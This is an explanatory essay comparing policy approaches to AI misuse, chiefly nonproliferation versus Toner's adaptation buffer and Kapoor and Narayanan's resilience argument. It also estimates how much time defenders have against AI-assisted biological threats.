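*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for limiting who has dangerous capabilities. It proposes tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and requiring strong safeguards. A single successful attack could kill a vast number of people, and in biology attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders. If so, it is much better to keep the capability from attackers than to respond after an attack.

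Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts the danger of misuse but rejects nonproliferation as the remedy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes the frontier, meaning the most powerful models of the day, from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. Governments can track who is building frontier models because these need huge numbers of chips. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls every year, so the number of people a government would have to watch keeps growing.

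She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its spread to everybody. During that time, governments can see what is coming and build defences. Developers can give them more time by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner supports both measures but opposes making an indefinite ban on access the main plan.

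Bernardi and colleagues organise the defences by describing harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy works on the first two links. Society can also act on the other three by making harmful use harder or riskier (in biology, through DNA screening and criminal penalties), stopping it from succeeding (through clean indoor air and masks), and limiting the damage if it does succeed (largely through vaccines and treatment). The framework helps people notice gaps, but not decide which defence is worth the money.

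Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who think AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, are more critical of restrictions. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that limits on AI companies would gain a few months at most and require ever-greater powers to enforce. A government serious about enforcement would have to license models, restrict open weights and control ordinary paid access. Such a policy also relies on a single barrier, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. They would focus instead on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

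Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes from computing. The American government once restricted encryption software but later gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them. These examples don't carry over well to biology, where defenders can't protect everyone by sending out an update. Kapoor and Narayanan argue separately that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and tacit know-how, and that governments can tighten control of those now without restricting AI.

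They also admit the main difficulty with their plan, which is that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the US government as bad at this. Restricting a few companies is tempting because the president can do it alone. A second-best restriction may sometimes be better than an excellent resilience plan that governments never carry out.

The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Toner wants delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders early access to new models can help. The camps disagree about what to do once the delay ends. People who want lasting limits would tighten them, which might involve surveillance, while the others would accept that the capability has spread.

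#### A few months for biology

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months on general ability and hacking, and nobody appears to have published a figure for biology. Even the fastest medical response on record took longer than that. The UK authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Years of research on related viruses had come first, and most of the world then waited much longer for a dose. A new drug often takes ten years or more to develop.

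So a buffer of a few months is far too short to invent a biological defence from nothing, but defenders may have more time than the lag suggests. They can start when they see a capability coming, and an untrained attacker who downloads a model still has to learn to work in a laboratory. Suppose forecasters give a year's warning, the open-weight lag is five months, and the attacker needs another year to learn the manual skills. Defenders would then have 29 months. That is enough to pass a screening law or stockpile masks, and possibly to build spare vaccine factories, but not to develop most new drugs. If there were no warning and the attacker were already trained, defenders would have only the five-month lag.

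The second case is more worrying, and it is why delaying access still has some value in biology. A trained person faces the lowest remaining barriers, and the lag may provide most of the time defenders get to prepare.

The buffer has arguably had one trial run. Toner thought it had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. If biology follows the same pattern as other skills, open-weight models reached that level some time ago. The policy record isn't encouraging, since by the start of 2026 the United States had still not replaced its screening framework, the EU had a proposal and the UK had voluntary guidance. But Active Site's trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, so OpenAI's warning may have come early, and governments may have more of the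 buffer left than the dates suggest.

Money alone won't fix this. The Federation of American Scientists cites BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological attacks on cities, which often raised the alarm over naturally occurring microbes. Officials came to distrust it, and responses became slower and more complicated. Fixing such a system takes years of testing in real cities, and most of that testing has to be done before an attack begins.

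Some defences work against many pathogens, so governments can build them before anyone knows which threat will come. Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antivirals and better monitoring of outbreaks. These would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so a government doesn't have to settle the argument about AI before paying for them.
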